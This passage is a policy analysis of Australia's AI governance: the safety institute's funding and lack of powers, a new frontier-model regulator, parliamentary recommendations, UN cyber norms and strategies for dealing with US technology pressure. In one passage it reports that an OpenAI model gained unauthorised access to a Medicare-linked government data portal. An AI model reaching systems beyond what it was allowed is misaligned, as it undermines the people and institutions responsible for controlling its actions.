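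The government allocated A$29.9 million to the safety institute. According to Australians for AI Safety, Britain's equivalent has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, roughly four times Australia's entire allocation. The ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, put Singapore's budget much lower, at about A$11 million a year, and Canada's at about A$50 million over five years. Australia would match Canada's annual rate if it spread its money over three years. The centre also reported strong support at an AI safety forum for a significantly larger Australian budget.

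### Testing without enforcement powers

A larger budget would not give the safety institute legal powers. If its staff found that a new model could help someone shut down a hospital's network, they could warn the developer, ministers and the public, but could not delay the model's release or fine the company. They would also need the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model, which might make them reluctant to criticise the company.

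One reply, based on Santow's argument, is that other regulators have powers but often lack technical knowledge. If a company made false claims about its model's safety, for example, the consumer regulator could use the safety institute's tests in a case against it. Developers might also share more with a body that cannot punish them. Charlton also defended testing in his speech, saying that people whose job is to probe AI systems had found alarming behaviour before it could appear "in the wild" and had published their findings.

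That confidence is hard to reconcile with an incident in June 2026, the month the safety institute opened, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. The public did not learn of it until September. The information was not sensitive personal data, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026), but the model had reached a real government system, and a safety institute can hardly investigate such incidents unless it knows about them.

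The case for enforcement powers is persuasive, but the safety institute need not hold them. A separate regulator could compel companies to report, and the institute could analyse what happened. Weaver doesn't appear to have said which arrangement she prefers. Independent tests partly address her complaint that companies mark their own homework, but only if the companies can't refuse to be tested.

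### A regulator for frontier AI

The government had already begun to move back towards binding rules before the Medicare incident became public. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a speech promising Australian standards for AI. In *AI in Australia's interests*, he argued that high national standards could make AI serve the country. A new Office of AI in his department would coordinate the design of the standards and bring together AI work from across government, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The office is similar to the coordination office in Weaver's model but covers only AI.

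Other ministers were to work on more familiar harms. The Attorney-General's Department listed further privacy reform, workplace safety, possible changes to consumer law on matters such as retail surveillance pricing, and a digital duty of care that would make AI companies build in safety. Weaver and Zoe Jay Hawkins had discussed AI safety and the duty of care with the podcaster Stilgherrian (2026) in March, but no response from Weaver to the July speech is readily available.

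After OpenAI disclosed the Medicare incident, the government commissioned a rapid review. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations and announced a regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and deployment, and notify the government quickly of incidents. The regulator could impose significant penalties. Business Standard reported that the review also recommended making it a crime for a company to create a model and fail to take reasonable steps to stop it doing harm.

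These plans revive some of what the government dropped in 2025, particularly on security and testing, but they cover far fewer companies. The guardrails would have applied, for example, to an employer using high-risk hiring software. The new regulator would deal with developers of frontier models, so a job applicant rejected using such software would still depend on existing law and whatever the other reforms add.

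The government has nearly reversed the order Weaver suggested in 2023, because it will have a dedicated regulator for the most advanced models before it has general rules for high-risk uses. The Medicare incident makes this easier to defend, because it showed that a frontier model can already cause problems. Weaver's doubts about dividing risks into short and long term look well founded, but a law on discrimination or bias would not have prevented the breach.

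### The joint committee's report

Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, with members from both major parties. The committee sent Albanese early advice on 12 October, nearly a month before he announced the regulator. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also proposed that any company wanting to train a new model in Australia first agree to let the security agencies examine the model early.

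The final report followed in November with more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* describes proposals for an AI safety regulator, a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, payment for creators whose work trains AI models, and earlier consultation with workers before employers introduce AI tools.

Neither outlet mentions evidence from Weaver or the Tech Policy Design Institute. It is also unclear whether she or the centre gave evidence to the Senate's 2024 inquiry. Her 2023 interview is still useful for judging the joint committee's proposals.

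Placing experts inside companies would provide some of the outside oversight she called for, but it could also lead to "capture". She called this the biggest risk in the government's cyber security partnerships with large companies, where officials could end up listening only to those companies. An expert who spends every day at OpenAI could come to see problems as OpenAI does. Paying the experts from public funds and rotating them between companies would reduce that risk.

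Her warning that companies might leave applies most directly to the condition on training. A developer that did not want to give security agencies early access could train its model abroad and still sell it to Australians. The duties Albanese announced would be harder to avoid because they would apply to frontier companies operating in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. His support is modest evidence that Australia can impose some duties without driving companies away, though reporting an incident is a much smaller burden on a developer than delaying a model.

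The permanent parliamentary committee would do some of what Weaver called "watching the watcher". It could question the new regulator in public, but it would not give companies or the public a way to appeal the regulator's decisions. The government was still writing the legislation when Albanese made his announcement.

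## International negotiation and Australia's dependence on foreign AI

Australia's planned AI regulator would oversee mostly American companies, so its success will depend partly on how the United States reacts. Weaver spent her last years as a diplomat working to get rival states to agree on rules for cyberspace. She has since argued that Australia should regulate technology in partnership with other countries, and her institute has published a method for working out what Australia can bargain with.

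### Two UN agreements on cyberspace

In 2015 a small group of government experts at the UN agreed on 11 cyber norms, voluntary rules for how states should behave in peacetime. The norms ask states to:

1. cooperate to keep digital systems stable and secure
2. consider all the relevant information before blaming another state for an incident
3. not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber acts
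4. help one another prosecute criminals and terrorists
5. respect human rights online, including privacy
6. not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure
7. protect their own critical infrastructure
8. respond when a state under attack asks for help
9. protect supply chains and curb the spread of malicious tools
10. report software vulnerabilities responsibly
11. not attack other countries' cyber emergency teams, or use their own to attack

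The next expert group ended in 2017 without a report, after a dispute over how international law applies. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two groups to discuss mostly the same issues. Russia sponsored the Open-Ended Working Group, which every member state could join. The United States sponsored a new Group of Governmental Experts, whose 25 member states included Australia, China, Russia and the United States. The two groups could easily have reached incompatible conclusions.

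Both reached consensus in 2021. The working group finished in March, with a report that reaffirmed the norms and said that international law, particularly the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace. It recommended that each government name a contact for emergencies, and it set principles for helping countries with less expertise. An explicit reference to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, was dropped from the agreed text.

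The expert group finished in May and went further on both points. It explained what each norm requires in practice. Under the third norm, for example, a state that learns of an attack from its territory should take reasonable steps to stop it, but need not monitor everything on its networks. The experts also said that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, and that states needed to study how and when its principles apply to cyber operations.

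The norms add to international law without replacing it. If a government disabled a foreign hospital's computers in peacetime, it would breach the sixth norm, and the victim state could say so publicly. But to take countermeasures (acts that would otherwise be illegal), the victim state would have to show that the attacker had also broken a binding rule. States still disagree about which binding rules such a cyber operation breaks.

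Australia, Mexico and other countries proposed a survey in which governments would record how far they had implemented the norms. The working group recommended that states carry out such surveys voluntarily. Australia and others also wanted the report to cover attacks on health care during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the final text stressed the protection of medical facilities. These gains were useful but modest, since a survey can show that a government has done nothing but cannot make it act. The proposals came from delegations, so Weaver's own contribution is hard to isolate.

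In April 2021, between the two agreements, the government launched DFAT's *International Cyber and Critical Technology Engagement Strategy*, which put cyber security and other important technologies into one foreign policy framework. Binding rules came later and cover only crime. DFAT's *Multilateral engagement* page describes a UN convention, adopted by consensus in December 2024, that criminalises serious cyber offences and helps countries share electronic evidence. States' own cyber operations remain subject to the voluntary norms and whatever existing international law requires.

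### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia joined both consensus reports, then invaded Ukraine nine months after the second. Weaver discussed the invasion on her podcast in March 2022 with Michele Markoff, a senior American cyber diplomat, and Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar of the European School of Management and Technology in Berlin. They talked about how states' attitudes and perceptions of threats had changed over years of cyber negotiations.

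In June she gave a keynote at CyCon, NATO's annual conference on cyber conflict, in Tallinn. According to *Tech Mirror*'s episode notes, she drew on the UN talks about humanitarian law and told the audience that the rules-based international order was "ours to lose" and that they would not get it back. She also discussed how to argue more persuasively for that order, especially regarding NATO's own cyber operations.

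This was a pointed remark to make to a NATO audience. Countries outside the alliance are more likely to defend the rules if they believe NATO members follow them too, and that is hard to demonstrate when cyber operations are secret.

The invasion is weak evidence against voluntary norms in particular, because Russia also broke the UN Charter's binding ban on the use of force. It does show that a state can agree to a text and then ignore its most important rule. The agreements still gave other governments a shared standard to cite when they condemned Russia and imposed sanctions.

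The norms are addressed to states, so they were also awkward to apply to other groups involved in the war. At the same conference, Weaver interviewed a spokesperson for the Cyber Partisans, a Belarusian resistance group that was trying to disrupt the invasion. A country that knowingly hosted such hackers might have to consider the third norm, however much it sympathised with them. The episode notes do not include Weaver's view on this.

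### A coalition to defend technology rules

By 2025 Weaver was also worried about the United States. Riley's *Building a multilateral coalition for global tech regulation* describes an interview for InnovationAus's podcast in which she said policymakers were facing three enormous changes at once: AI was advancing quickly, the balance of power was shifting largely because of President Donald Trump, and there were more significant conflicts than at any time since the Second World War. She compared this to the invention of electricity coinciding with the fall of the Berlin Wall, but "with more negative connotations for democracies like Australia". She made a similar case about the balance of power in a July 2025 radio interview, Triple R's *Technology and Geopolitics with Johanna Weaver*.

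Weaver and Hawkins had set out a response in the "Tech Wars" issue of the journal *Australian Foreign Affairs*. Their Interoperable Tech Regulation Initiative would be a coalition of countries that want to reassert their right to regulate technology within their borders. If another government economically coerced one member, the others would in principle "stand with that country", so the coercing government would face several markets instead of one.

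The proposal addresses a concern Weaver raised in 2023, that companies would leave Australia if it acted alone on AI. A company might leave a market of 27 million people to avoid a costly rule, but it would be much less likely to leave a dozen countries at once.

Riley does not name any prospective members or specify which rules they would align. The word "interoperable" suggests that members would keep their own laws but make them work together. For example, a company might have an AI model tested once and use the results in every member country. The lower costs would give it a reason to accept the rules, which a promise of mutual defence alone would not do.

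Weaver based her case for Australian leadership partly on cyber diplomacy. She said Australia had been the first country to appoint a cyber ambassador and had taken part in detailed technology negotiations at the UN for years. It had also regulated online safety and digital platforms at home, though she conceded those rules had many problems. In 2023 she also linked AI governance to diplomacy by comparing chip tracking to arms control. She does not appear to have proposed an AI version of the 11 norms.

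Her UN experience is relevant to convening a group, but the UN processes included the rivals whose behaviour the rules were meant to restrain, and no country was asked to pay for another's defence. The proposed coalition would leave out the country most likely to apply the pressure and would ask its members to accept real costs.

### Pressure from the United States

The threat was already visible when Weaver and Hawkins wrote. In March 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and X, urged Trump to bring Australia's News Media Bargaining Code into a trade dispute. The code is a 2021 law designed to make large platforms pay for news. The association also complained about Australia's proposed rules for high-risk AI, The Strategist reported.

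Amazon and Apple also contribute to the institute's fund, so Weaver was proposing a defence against the sort of pressure that their trade association had asked for. Her proposal is better evidence of the institute's independence than its mix of funders is, although a trade association's position need not match every member's.

Suppose the United States put a tariff on Australian beef because of the code. Canada or Japan might issue a statement of support at little risk to themselves, but it would probably achieve little. If they put their own tariffs on American goods, Washington would have more reason to back down, but Canadian and Japanese exporters might then face retaliation over an Australian media law. Governments under pressure from those exporters would be tempted to leave the coalition.

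The European Union has tried to solve this with an anti-coercion law, in force since 2023. Member governments vote on whether another country is using coercion, and the EU can then respond with tariffs or other restrictions. But the EU already had a common trade policy and institutions to run it. Weaver and Hawkins' coalition would have neither at the start, so it would need to decide in advance what counts as coercion and what members owe one another.

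Washington could also offer coalition members separate deals. Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre, notes that the United States has signed technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea. It tied the British agreement to progress on unrelated trade issues, which allowed it to suspend the agreement as a punishment. Australia is negotiating one too. Australia and three other obvious candidates for a coalition therefore have something to lose by joining.

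A looser version might still work, in which countries share drafts of their laws, recognise each other's tests and announce new rules together, so that no one country stands out as a target. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* (2026) gives a fairly optimistic account of this direction, describing smaller democracies as steadily building the leverage to set their own terms on AI.

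### What the institute means by AI agency

A country needs to know what it can bargain with before it joins a coalition or negotiates with Washington. The Tech Policy Design Institute's *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency*, published in June 2026, offers a way to find out. Hawkins was the lead author, and the co-authors include Meredith Hodgman, Mercedes Page, and Vili Lehdonvirta of the Oxford Internet Institute. Rebecca Razavi also worked on the research.

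As the institute's head, Weaver promoted the findings. She said the debate about AI sovereignty had become stuck on a choice between complete self-sufficiency and complete dependence, which she called a "false binary" because every country relies on others. AI agency means a country's power to shape its AI future while relying on foreign suppliers.

A draft in November 2025 covered 101 capabilities, and the final version has 103. As described in ACS's *From AI Sovereignty to AI Agency*, they fall into six layers:

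- infrastructure and resources, such as minerals and data centres
- data, including how organisations collect and manage it
- models and applications
- innovation and adoption
- skills
- governance

The Tech Policy Design Institute scores each capability in stages. Assessors first rate how developed it is (its "maturity"). They then rate the country's sovereignty over it on four measures. "Access" covers what the country can get from foreign partners, and "control" covers what it can govern itself. "Choice" measures resilience, including whether the country has alternatives if a supplier fails. "Leverage" measures whether other countries need what it has. Finally, assessors consider how scarce the capability is worldwide and combine everything into an agency score. The draft used separate scores for "power" and "opportunity".

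More than 250 experts contributed to the Australian assessment. It found that most of the country's capabilities were still emerging, but that its agency was very high in eight capabilities, high in another 58 and low in only two. Spatial Source's *Geospatial features strongly in Australian AI report* (2026) lists the eight. Five are data or resources from Australia's land, people and public services: critical minerals, and medical, geospatial, environmental and demographic data. The other three are infrastructure data, computer vision models, and international influence and norm-shaping, the field in which Weaver built her reputation.

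According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, the institute found that every significant commitment in the National AI Plan matched the evidence, a flattering result for a government that helps fund the institute. However, *Australia has high AI agency in eight capabilities* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the plan gave significant support to only two of the eight strongest capabilities, and that the institute named regulatory oversight among the gaps to fix.

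The count of 66 high or very high scores is easy to misread because the capabilities are not equally important. Excellent medical data won't help a hospital much if it loses access to the model that analyses the data. The institute responds that a country should use its strengths to make up for its weaknesses, so Australia's position depends on whether it can make those trades.

### Critical minerals as a bargaining chip

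Hawkins's main example is using Australia's critical minerals to secure advanced AI chips. An assessor scoring minerals would first consider maturity. Australia has a large mining industry but refines little of its ore into material that factories can use. Asialink's *AI+ implementation and the limits of Australia’s minerals leverage* reports that China refines roughly 95% of Australian lithium and has around 90% of the world's rare-earth processing capacity.

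Australia has strong control over mining, since its governments decide who can dig and on what terms, but much less control once the ore leaves. Its choice is also limited at that point, because there are few refineries outside China. Leverage and scarcity favour Australia, because the United States and its allies badly want supplies that China cannot cut off. The institute's overall rating is very high.

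That rating seems fair for the ore but too high as a guide to bargaining power. Merchant notes that American manufacturers need processed minerals. She finds that only in neodymium and praseodymium, a pair of rare earths used in magnets and counted as one product, is Australia's projected share of non-Chinese supply large enough to bargain with. Gallium, which chipmakers use, could become a second such product if Australia added another refinery, at Pinjarra in Western Australia, to its programme.

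Hawkins compared the strategy to Albanese's use of Australian gas to secure diesel. But Australia can ship its gas ready for use, while most of its lithium has to go through a Chinese refinery first. Minerals could become a good bargaining chip, but only after Australia has paid for refineries.

### Managed dependence on the United States

The same month the institute published its assessment, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone, including Americans. Weaver's podcast released an episode on AI agency and Mythos 5. Merchant treats the order as proof that Washington is able and willing to restrict what its allies can use.

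Merchant agrees with the institute that Australia should not try to build frontier models. One estimate she cites puts the cost at around US$500 billion, while the most detailed Australian proposal for government-owned "AI factories" would cost at most A$5 billion over five years. Some local companies disagree. Hendry (2026) reports in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* that they urged a parliamentary committee to support AI built in Australia from the ground up, even if favouring local suppliers meant bypassing free trade agreements. Doing so could give Washington another trade complaint.

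Merchant's alternative is "managed dependence". Australia would accept that it relies on the United States and negotiate firm terms while it still has something to offer. It would seek three kinds of agreement:

- with the US government, an exemption from export controls on frontier models
- with the leading AI companies, access to new models on the same terms as American customers
- with data centre operators, guaranteed computing capacity for sensitive Australian work, in return for favourable conditions for building

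In exchange, Australia would offer minerals, sites and energy for training American models, and help testing models for national security risks. Merchant opposes threatening to withhold any of these, because their value to Washington depends on Australia being a trusted ally. She hopes that the more American companies invest in Australia, the more the United States would lose by cutting Australia off.

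Merchant and Weaver differ most over the United States. Weaver sees it as a less reliable partner and wants other countries' support when it applies pressure, while Merchant sees the alliance as Australia's main advantage. Merchant's own evidence weakens her view, since the June order covered all foreign nationals, including allies, and the British agreement was suspended. She could reply that Australia had no exemption in June and that its agreement should be independent of trade disputes, but a government that wants to break such a promise can usually find a reason.

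Weaver's coalition might help Australia defend an online safety law, but no group of middle powers could replace a frontier model if Washington cut off access. Australia may therefore need both an agreement with the United States on access and partners elsewhere on regulation. The two could conflict if Australia joined its partners in retaliating against American tariffs while asking for an exemption from American export controls.

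Having alternatives would help under either strategy. Australia has committed its Top Secret government cloud, a A$2 billion project due to start operating in 2027, to Amazon Web Services. Merchant notes that Australia has no other platform at that level of classification. A second provider would give Australia more choice, as the institute measures it, but a second American provider would protect Australia only in a dispute with Amazon, not in one with the US government.
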